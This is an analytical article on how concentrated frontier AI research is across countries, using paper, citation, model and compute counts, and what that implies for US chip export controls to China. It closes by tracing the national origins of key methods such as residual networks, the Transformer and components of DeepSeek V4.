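# How Concentrated Frontier AI Research Is, and What That Means for Chip Export Controls

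## What goes into a frontier model, and why geography matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can write text, produce code and work through mathematics, while older AI systems mostly did one job each. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, and many governments now treat the ability to build them as a matter of national power. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips needed to build these models. Supporters of the policy usually assume that American companies hold a lead and that withholding chips is a good way to keep it. Whether they are right depends partly on where the ideas behind the models come from and how quickly those ideas reach other countries.

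### How developers make a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the network by showing it an example, measuring how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

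The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, mostly from the internet, and clean it. In pre-training, the network learns from this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge whose responses still need refining. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the correct result of a calculation. Post-training needs less computing but much more human labour than pre-training. Since the start of 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question than from making the networks bigger.

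All of this takes four inputs: compute, data, methods and know-how.

Compute, the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with models, is the expensive input. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether states can build their own AI, reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme in the 2026 generation, and projections of one to three billion for late 2027. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs close to forty billion. The final training run is only a small part of the cost of a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. For 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's commitments for compute of every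 kind at roughly $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure.

Companies spend like this because the return is fairly predictable. As *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recounts, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that performance improves along a power law as models and datasets grow, and researchers at OpenAI extended the result to the transformer, the network design under most current models. If L is the error and C the compute, L is roughly proportional to C^(−α), where α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. More compute keeps reducing the error, but the gains get very expensive, and a developer with a tenth of the chips falls behind by a predictable amount.

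A network learns from data, and the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey. Quality can substitute for quantity to a surprising degree. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the American nonprofit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 yet performs comparably on several tests, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful pruning and selection of the training data.

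Methods are the designs and procedures for laying out the network, adjusting its weights and choosing what to reward. Better methods give the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute, and people in the field call this algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company with 10,000 chips and a procedure that needs a quarter of the usual calculation has the same effective compute as a company with 40,000 of the same chips and the usual procedure. Two well-known examples of better methods came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. MLA reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO is a more efficient way to run the reward step in post-training.

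Know-how is the practical skill that people get by building models and that papers leave out. When a training run uses a hundred thousand chips, some fail every day, and training can become unstable for reasons that never appeared in small tests. Engineers who have been through this know which warning signs to ignore. Know-how is the hardest input to measure, and the best-known framework, the "AI Triad" of data, algorithms and compute, does not list it separately. The framework is by Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI.

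According to *The LLM Mirage*, Buchanan concluded from the triad that data was "overvalued and overhyped" as a target for controls, while compute gave the United States a durable advantage, because only a few places make advanced chips and a state can license their export. Stanford HAI reports that a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that chips from the American company Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. A chip is a physical object with a factory, a buyer and a shipping address, whereas a method can be shared in a few pages of text or a remark over lunch, and people can take know-how with them when they change jobs.

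### Who makes them, and what "open-weight" means

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the technology commentator Gul (2026) describes the top of the field as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models in the United States. In China, by contrast, Gul shows many companies maintaining their own model families, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, as well as younger companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund) and Z.ai (a spin-off from Tsinghua University). The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models. OpenRouter ranks models by usage, and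 cheap models do well there, so the ranking is better evidence that Meituan built something useful than that it reached the frontier.

Other countries build models too, but most are well short of the frontier. Stanford HAI uses a list of "notable" models, a wider class than frontier models that includes historically important and highly cited ones. For 2025, the list has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

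American and Chinese developers also differ in how much of their models they release. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never see the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the release need not include the training data or the training code. The formal definition of open source requires much more, including an account of the training data, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and code together.

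Some companies also publish much of their engineering. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, along with a technical report and key infrastructure from its training (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*).

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot take them back, and a company in any country can run, study and adapt the model. But the weights do not show which data the developer discarded or which experiments failed before one worked. A country that downloads a strong model can therefore use it without being able to make the next one.

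Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main website for sharing models, found that leading open models reach similar scores on some tests two to five months after the best closed models. Chinese developers made most of the popular open models.

### Three things that "AI research" can mean

Arguments about who leads in AI research often go wrong because the phrase covers three different activities.

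One input to a frontier model is published science, meaning papers, conference talks and public code that anyone can read on the day they appear. Stanford HAI finds that China leads the world in AI publications and citations, even though the United States produces more notable models. This suggests that AI research includes more than published science.

Another input is the body of unpublished methods inside companies, which has grown as the leading developers have stopped describing their work. For several of the models that used the most computing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset or the length of training. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, 80 were released without their training code. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported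 that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what independent testers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. This secrecy makes it hard to count ideas by country. A method that a company keeps to itself produces no paper and no citations, so publication counts will tend to understate the contribution of whichever country hosts the most secretive companies, which at present is probably the United States. Outsiders can see such methods only indirectly, in how well the finished models perform for the compute that went into them.

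The remaining activity is the engineering of large training runs, which involves most of the know-how. A team may fully understand a method from a paper and still fail to make it work across tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI points out that the companies with the most compute may tend to stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs them many times more, while smaller developers have a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. Meituan's training run on Chinese chips was an engineering achievement of this kind, wherever its methods came from.

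The three activities spread at different speeds. A paper can be sent abroad in seconds. An unpublished method usually spreads when someone who knows it takes it elsewhere or a rival works it out from the outside. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, also passes on some of the capability. Engineering skill moves with experienced staff, or a team has to build it up through its own failures.

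### Withholding chips and withholding ideas

Chip export controls are US rules that require a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to certain countries, chiefly China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 also covers chips bound for data centres in other countries that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits by renting the chips remotely.

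The controls act on objects, not ideas. A country can withhold an idea only if the idea arises mainly within its borders and stays there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is one of the works that doubt the second condition. It argues that important insights rarely stay in one institution or nation, because of open research and the movement of researchers between employers and countries. One of its examples is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, which led to a wave of derivative models. This example is weaker than it looks, because the leak exposed model weights rather than methods. Whether the methods behind today's closed models spread as easily is a harder question that needs its own evidence.

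This debate often conflates two beliefs about rivals. One is that their researchers could not invent frontier methods on their own. The other is that they lack the chips, power, money or engineers to use those methods in a frontier-scale training run, whoever invented them. Either can be true without the other. DeepSeek invented MLA and GRPO with far less compute than the American leaders had. A rich state that bought a hundred thousand chips and hired nobody who had ever trained a large model would have the compute but not the expertise to invent such methods.

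Chip counts can't test the belief about invention. That requires tracing particular advances to find out which team had each one first, where its members worked and studied, and whether a second team reached the same result independently. Testing the belief about scale requires data on chip stocks, electricity, budgets, and the size of the largest training runs, rather than the number of papers published, along with the time one country needs to match a level that another has reached.

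Time matters because hardly anyone can be kept from building a given model forever. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a developer could spend less than ten million dollars to copy a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions to train, so a determined state can always build an older model. "Cannot build this at scale" is therefore a claim about the newest models and how long others are delayed in building them.

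Chip controls rest mainly on the belief about scale, since they could hold back a rival that has excellent researchers but too few chips. The belief about invention also matters, because most research compute goes to finding out what works. A chip shortage may therefore slow a country's inventing as well as its building, and if it does, the controls have a larger effect than the price of a final training run would suggest. Leaks reduce that effect. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. In OpenAI's 2024 accounts, research compute other than final training runs came to about $4.5 billion. That is a rough ceiling on what a year of OpenAI's lessons might have been worth to a rival short of chips, because some of the money paid for work on later models and a newcomer would still have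 to run some tests of its own.

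## How concentrated AI research is, measure by measure

How concentrated AI research looks depends on the measure. China published about three times as many AI papers as the United States in 2025, according to Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The United States leads in notable models, by Stanford HAI's count. It leads by a much wider margin in computing power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI's survey of over 500 large AI computing systems, based on public data.

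| What is counted | United States | China | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2025 (Hung) | 12% | 36% | EU 12%, India 10% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, by authors' countries (Stanford HAI) | 46 | 41 | Hong Kong 15, Australia 14 |
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5 |
| AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | about 75% | about 15% | everyone else about 10% |

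### All AI papers

Hung counted papers tagged "AI" or "machine learning" in OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million scholarly works. This selection is conservative because it leaves out papers on computer vision or language processing that carry neither tag. Hung divided credit for each paper among countries according to the share of its authors working in each. A paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four sixths of a paper for the United States and one sixth each for China and France.

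On this count, China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025. The United States' share fell from 27.6% to 12.0% and the European Union's from 29.5% to 12.4%, while India's rose from 1.1% to 9.8%. But China's share dropped from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, and most of its present lead dates from after 2020. The 2025 figures are provisional, since databases take months to index new papers. A country's share can fall while its output grows, because the world total has grown so much.

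A single number for concentration makes these shares easier to compare with others. Economists who study markets square each firm's share and add up the squares, and the same index (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index) works for countries. With shares written as fractions of 1,

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one country has everything, H is 1. If n countries have equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H is the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same concentration.

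For AI papers in 2025, the four largest shares contribute 0.359² + 0.124² + 0.120² + 0.098², or about 0.168, to H. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore together add about 0.003. H is therefore about 0.17, equivalent to six countries of equal size. For supercomputer performance, the two largest shares contribute 0.75² + 0.15², or 0.585, and the remaining tenth can add at most 0.01. H is therefore about 0.59, equivalent to about 1.7 countries of equal size. Paper-writing is spread fairly widely, even with China far in front, while most large-scale computing is in one country.

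Hung calculated the index for every year and found a statistically significant rise since 2013. The shares in the paper support a rise, but a late one. With the EU as a single unit, H was about 0.12 in both 2015 and 2020 and 0.17 in 2025. Whether H has risen since 2000 depends on how Europe is treated. With the EU as a single unit, H was 0.18 in 2000, slightly above today's level, because the EU and the United States then dominated together. With the EU split into its member states, H rose from about 0.10 in 2000 to 0.16 in 2025. Hung's set of twelve "countries" includes the EU as well as Germany, France and Spain, so an index summed over all twelve would count those three twice.

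Counts of AI papers published worldwide in 2024 differ more than fifteenfold because sources define an AI paper differently. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), a release from the research-data company Digital Science, uses a narrow selection of about 60,000 papers, according to UKSG, a scholarly publishing association that reposted it. Stanford HAI counted 258,000, including only English-language work in computer science. The white paper behind Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) attributes 273,900 papers to China alone, or 29% of the total, which implies roughly 940,000 worldwide.

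China's share varies much less. Hung puts it at 33% in 2024. Stanford HAI reports only 17.8%, but its database had no country for 39% of the papers that year. Among papers with a known country, China's share is 29%, the same as in the white paper, and the American share is 12%. These shares apply to all papers only if the unidentified ones resemble the rest, which nobody has checked.

Stanford HAI also gives every country on a paper a full credit, so the six-author example would add one paper each to the American, Chinese and French totals. This favours countries whose researchers often join foreign teams. The choice of counting method matters more than it used to. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) found in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* that nearly half of the papers in leading AI journals and conferences in 2020 had authors in more than one country. Splitting the credit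 is better, though it is still hard to apply to researchers who hold posts in two countries.

### Highly cited papers

A paper count weights a breakthrough and a routine application equally. Citations partly correct for this, and they narrow China's lead. In Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, American researchers contributed to 64 papers from 2021 and 46 from 2024. Chinese researchers contributed to 33 from 2021 and 41 from 2024.

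Stanford HAI credits each country on a paper once here too, so these counts are not shares. The ten leading countries and territories received 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024, and the 46 American credits are about 30% of that total. The list also changes as citations accumulate, so the ranking for 2024 is less settled than the one for 2021.

Hung goes further, concluding that China now leads in quality as well as volume, with about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025. The same study puts the average Chinese paper at about 38 citations in 2025 and the average American one at about 15. That can't be right if it refers to papers published in 2025, since most of them were only a few months old when Hung did the analysis. Stanford HAI's figures, from the same database, give the United States more citations per paper. It had 7.3% of AI papers in 2024 and 12.6% of citations, a ratio of 1.7,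 while China had 17.8% of papers and 20.6% of citations, a ratio of about 1.2. China's lead in total citations looks solid, but its lead in citations per paper is doubtful.

*The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* (Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller) examined 397,967 papers on AI in the life sciences from 2000 to 2022. Asia published the most, but North America and Europe contributed most of the work in high-ranking journals and drew up to 50% more citations than other regions.

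Home bias, the tendency to cite work from one's own country, affects all citation measures. Stanford HAI documents it for patents, where inventors in every country mostly cite domestic inventions. Researchers probably do the same when they cite papers. Suppose that 60% of references go to domestic work and that reference lists are equally long everywhere. A country with 36% of the world's papers would then receive about 22% of all citations (0.6 × 0.36) even if no one abroad cited it. A large country's citation share therefore partly reflects its publication share, and counting only foreign citations would be a fairer test of influence.

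China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, compared with 30% for Chinese patents. The bias toward citing domestic patents is also uneven. American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less.

Many of the strongest papers have both American and Chinese authors. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that joint work by American and Chinese researchers has more impact than work by either side alone. Their study appeared while both governments were adopting policies that discourage such work. Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage for international teams in general: an international paper had 24% higher odds of landing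 in the most-cited 5% of its year, after adjusting for team size, company involvement, year, subfield and the topic's fit with a country's existing strengths. Part of this is probably selection, since strong researchers find foreign partners more easily. A count that credits each country in full includes every joint paper in both totals, so the American 46 and the Chinese 41 overlap by an unknown number.

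The most serious gap in any count of papers is the work that companies never publish. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but only 11.5% of AI papers with a known affiliation came from industry, according to Stanford HAI. Between 2022 and 2024, company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 to 6, and American papers fell from 58 to 46. Stanford HAI does not report which countries lost the company papers, so the similar drops may be a coincidence, but they are what one would expect if American companies had stopped publishing their best work. Industry also writes a larger share of American AI papers (about a quarter) than of Chinese ones (18%), so secrecy probably removes more from the American total. Hung also notes that leading American researchers have moved from universities into companies, whose work is less likely to reach the database. None of these counts shows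 which team had an important idea first.

### Specialisation

A country's share of papers depends heavily on its size. To find out what a country concentrates on, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, used a ratio that removes size:

R = (country's deep learning papers ÷ country's computer science papers) ÷ (world's deep learning papers ÷ world's computer science papers)

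Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is the approach behind all current frontier models. It made up about 11% of the papers in the data. A country with 1,000 computer science papers, 220 on deep learning, would have R = 0.22 ÷ 0.11 = 2, twice the world's average emphasis. A value below 1 means the country emphasizes deep learning less than the world does. Singapore can score higher than the United States on this ratio while publishing far fewer papers.

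Klinger and colleagues started with about 134,000 computer science and machine learning papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before or alongside formal publication. They matched the papers to a second database to confirm publication and collect citations, and to a third to locate each author's institution. They then used an algorithm that detects words occurring together to identify about 15,000 papers on deep learning. To filter out weak work, they compared countries using only papers with more citations than the median for their year.

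China had the strongest specialisation in deep learning, even before 2012, when a landmark paper on image recognition brought the method to wide attention. Singapore and South Korea were quickly becoming more specialised, and Canada and the United States had also moved towards deep learning. Most European countries had moved away from it. The United Kingdom and France were exceptions, though France started from a low level.

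They also compared the geography of deep learning with that of computer science as a whole, and found deep learning more concentrated throughout their data, which run from 2009 to 2017. The top ten countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers dropped suddenly around 2012, as newcomers entered, and then rose again. Klinger and colleagues suggest that researchers doing complex work benefit from being near each other, and that the opportunity for new countries to enter might be closing. They add that computer science in general showed a similar dip and recovery, so some of the pattern may come from the growing use of arXiv. Countries also differ in how readily their researchers post there. The data predate the dominance of large language models, so they can't show how concentrated deep learning is today.

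Deep learning is used more widely than it is developed. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) found in *Deep Learning in Science* that scientists in every discipline and around the world had adopted it as a research tool, and that adoption had grown exponentially. A method that starts in a few places can be in use nearly everywhere within a decade.

In a November 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues applied the same ratio to topics within AI. They sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and examined the six countries that publish most, which together produced 60% of the papers. The United States specialises in many topics, particularly language processing and robotics. China's strengths are computer vision and older statistical methods such as clustering. Japan concentrates on robotics and manufacturing, Germany stands out in language processing, and France leans towards mathematical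 topics.

These profiles change slowly. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely two topics are related by how much their authors overlap, and found that countries tend to develop new specialisations close to ones they already have. China was already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, while the American advantage in language processing appeared only in the 2010s. Papers close to a country's existing strengths were also more likely to become highly cited. These findings suggest that a government can't quickly buy expertise in an arbitrary part of AI. But the data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the surge of Chinese work on language models, and the American lead in language papers may well have shrunk since.

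### Notable models

Counting models avoids part of the secrecy problem, because a company that publishes nothing about its methods still has to release a product. For the 95 notable models of 2025, the index is about 0.38, the same as if 2.6 countries had each released an equal share. Models are much more concentrated than papers but less concentrated than compute. All the major regions released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

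Epoch AI's staff choose the entries on the list by hand. A model can qualify through historical importance, citations or advancing the state of the art, and all these criteria leave room for judgement. Staff who read mostly English-language news could overlook Chinese models, for example. If they had missed ten, the true count would be 50 American models to 40 Chinese, and the American lead would shrink from 67% to 25%, but the index would barely move, from 0.38 to 0.37. Errors like this could therefore greatly change the gap between the two countries, but would have little effect on the finding that they make nearly all notable models.

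Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in several countries counts once for each. The count gives a frontier model and a small specialised one the same weight. It also leaves out models that companies keep for internal use and never announce, which probably lowers the American figure most.

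### Compute

The survey behind the 75% and 15% figures recorded where supercomputers are located, but their users may be in other countries. Chinese companies rent computing capacity abroad, which is why BIS extended its controls to such data centres in November 2026. The survey also relied on public information, so it will have missed systems that their owners haven't disclosed.

The survey's figures are old for this field. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 9.6 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 17.1 million by the end of that year. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown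 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most of the capacity in use today must therefore have come after the survey, and the split between countries could have changed.

Evidence from single sites suggests that it has not changed much in China's favour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available to Huawei. A third building began operating in August 2026 and brought the site to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

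Epoch AI also tracks which AI data centre is the largest in the world at each date. In August 2024 it was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, a size Horinger reached two years later. The record has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which is less than the 200,000 that Colossus 1, an American site, had in February 2025.

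Horinger runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them. Epoch AI traces the shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei by then, up from almost three times. H100-equivalents leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, so they are only a rough guide to what a site can train. Comparing two sites also doesn't show how the two countries compare, because China may have many medium-sized centres, whose combined capacity Epoch AI's page on Horinger does not estimate.

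The number of data centres is a much worse measure because, as Stanford HAI warns, it takes no account of their size. Stanford HAI reports that the United States had 5,427 in 2025, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. This count puts Germany ahead of China, although China is widely believed to have more AI compute.

### Companies and cities

Notable models are also concentrated among companies, which national totals don't show. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, for a combined 42. Anthropic followed with 7 and xAI with 5. The index for organisations is only about 0.09, the same as if eleven developers had each released an equal number of models. Two countries dominate the list because each has several competing companies, and no single company accounts for most of either country's total.

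Compute is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But ownership is a poor guide to who does research with the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes owners from users. For example, Anthropic rents chips from Google that Google's own researchers can't use. Much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top developers, though their share is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. The American 75% is therefore an upper limit on the compute that American frontier researchers have for experiments, and a country with a smaller total could close part of the gap by giving more of it to a few strong teams.

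Researchers also cluster in particular cities. *The Beijing dilemma*, a study published by Brookings, uses more than two million AI papers to compare cities by their number of papers, citations and resident AI researchers, and singles out Beijing. Researchers can also be counted by where they studied instead of where they work, which changes each place's share of those who publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

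Beijing is prominent in Chinese AI research, but institutions elsewhere in China also contribute. Digital Science found 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, and contrasted this with the clustered hubs of Western countries. Fifty papers a year is not many for a large university, so the count is better evidence that many institutions do AI research than that all 156 have strong groups.

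In the United States, technology companies are more geographically concentrated than AI papers. Klinger and colleagues found that California accounted for 7% of the research activity in their arXiv data but 15% of the technology organisations in a global business directory. Since 2018, when those figures were recorded, the leading American developers have become larger and more secretive. If much of the important work now happens inside them, counts of published papers understate how much of it takes place around San Francisco.

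## Where the main advances came from

To find out which team had an important idea first, one has to find the paper that introduced it and look up who wrote it and where. Even then, it may be unclear which country to credit, because there are three reasonable ways to decide.

An advance can be assigned to the country where the researchers worked when they made it (place of work), where they studied (place of training), or where their employer has its headquarters (ownership). Place of work is the relevant measure for judging whether researchers in China can invent frontier methods. Place of training matters more for decisions about universities and student visas. Ownership matters for secrecy, because the employer decides whether to publish.

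### Three advances with mixed origins

In 2015 the best image-recognition networks had about twenty layers, and adding many more made them worse, even on the examples they had trained on. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing solved the problem with residual networks. A layer in such a network does not have to produce a whole new version of its input x. It computes only a correction F(x), and the network adds the two:

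output = x + F(x)

A layer that has nothing useful to add can keep F(x) near zero and pass its input along. During training, the error signal also travels back through the addition without fading. The team trained networks of 152 layers, and Transformers use the same addition around each layer. The team's paper is the most cited of the century by the journal *Nature*'s count, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

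Residual networks were developed in China, and all four authors studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong. By ownership the work is American, because Microsoft paid for it and could have kept it private. Kaiming He, the lead author, has since moved to the United States, where he works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

The Transformer has a different mixture. Earlier language models read a sentence one word at a time, which wasted most of a modern chip's ability to do many calculations at once. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published a network that handles all the words together and relies on attention, a way for each token to draw information from the others. The network gives every token a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information it passes on), and computes

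attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values.

The Transformer is American by place of work and ownership, but only one of its eight authors, Noam Shazeer, earned a first degree in the United States. Two earned theirs in India, and one each in Canada, Germany, Poland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

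DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and still has its main laboratory there, but has belonged to the American company Google since 2014. In 2022 one of its teams, based mostly in Britain, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more training text. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so doubling the network's size halves the text it can be trained on with the same compute. After training more than 400 models, the team found that N and D should grow together, and that most developers had made their networks too large for their data. The team demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier DeepMind model but performed better with about the same training compute.

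All three advances are American by ownership, but by where the work was done, one is Chinese, one is American and one is mostly British. Whether it is true that "most of the breakthroughs came from" some country can therefore depend on a definition that the speaker has probably not stated.

### Taking a Chinese model apart

Tracing where the main parts of one recent model came from is a better test than three famous cases, which prove little about the field as a whole. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026 with open weights and a detailed technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4 shows the company's methods as of mid-2026, since DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September as the smallest model in a new architecture family.

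Text enters the model as subword tokens. Rico Sennrich and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh introduced these to translation systems in 2015, adapting a data-compression method from 1994. The method repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into familiar pieces. The tokens then pass through a Transformer, whose attention mechanism comes from a translation system that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built in Montreal in 2014.

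Attention by itself ignores the order of words. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, proposed rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token's query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. As a result, position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them. Su had described the method on a Chinese-language blog, and the volunteer research group EleutherAI soon used it in an English-language model. It is one of the few Chinese methods from before 2024 that Western developers adopted almost universally. V4 applies the rotation to only 64 of the 512 numbers in each vector.

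RMSNorm, by Biao Zhang and Sennrich (2019), divides each vector by its typical size to keep numbers from growing out of control as they pass through the layers. It simplifies an earlier method from Toronto. SwiGLU, by Shazeer (2020), is a gated activation used between attention layers. It lets one set of numbers control how much of another set gets through.

V4 also uses a mixture of experts. Each layer holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can store a great deal without using all of it for every token. Shazeer and colleagues at Google made this work for large language models in 2017. DeepSeek's variant, which Damai Dai and colleagues published in January 2024, has many narrow experts and one shared expert that processes every token. The larger V4 has 384 narrow experts in each layer and uses six per token.

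The residual addition has changed as well. In 2024 Defa Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance widened the path that carries x between layers into several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them, a design called hyper-connections. V4 has four streams, and the update becomes

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

where X holds the four streams, A combines them into one input for the layer, C spreads the layer's output across them, and B mixes the old streams. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many such layers. Their fix requires every entry of B to be at least zero and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing with such a matrix can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are.

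DeepSeek V4 uses a new form of attention in place of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the company had introduced only two years earlier. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some V4 layers reduce this work by merging the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and using only the 1,024 most relevant entries for each token. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and a tenth of the storage for keys and values.

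During training, V4 learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta's laboratory in Paris published a version of this method, called multi-token prediction, in April 2024. The extra predictions also speed up text generation, because the model can draft several tokens and check them together.

The optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. For years the standard choice was AdamW, by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg (2017), and V4 keeps it for a few modules. Everything else uses Muon, which Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher in the United States, and six collaborators released in 2024 in a blog post. An update to a matrix of weights usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths so that every direction gets a similar step. An exact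 calculation would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a simple polynomial to each strength σ. In V4's last two rounds it is

σ → 2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵

which turns 0.8 into 0.996 in one round and leaves 1 unchanged.

Jordan's group had mostly tested Muon on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot AI worked out how to use it at scale with a few changes, and reported that it needed about half the compute of AdamW. Su, who developed rotary embeddings, was among the researchers. V4 uses Moonshot's changes. Whether Muon counts as American or partly Chinese depends on whether credit goes only to the first version or also to the first proof that it works in a large model.

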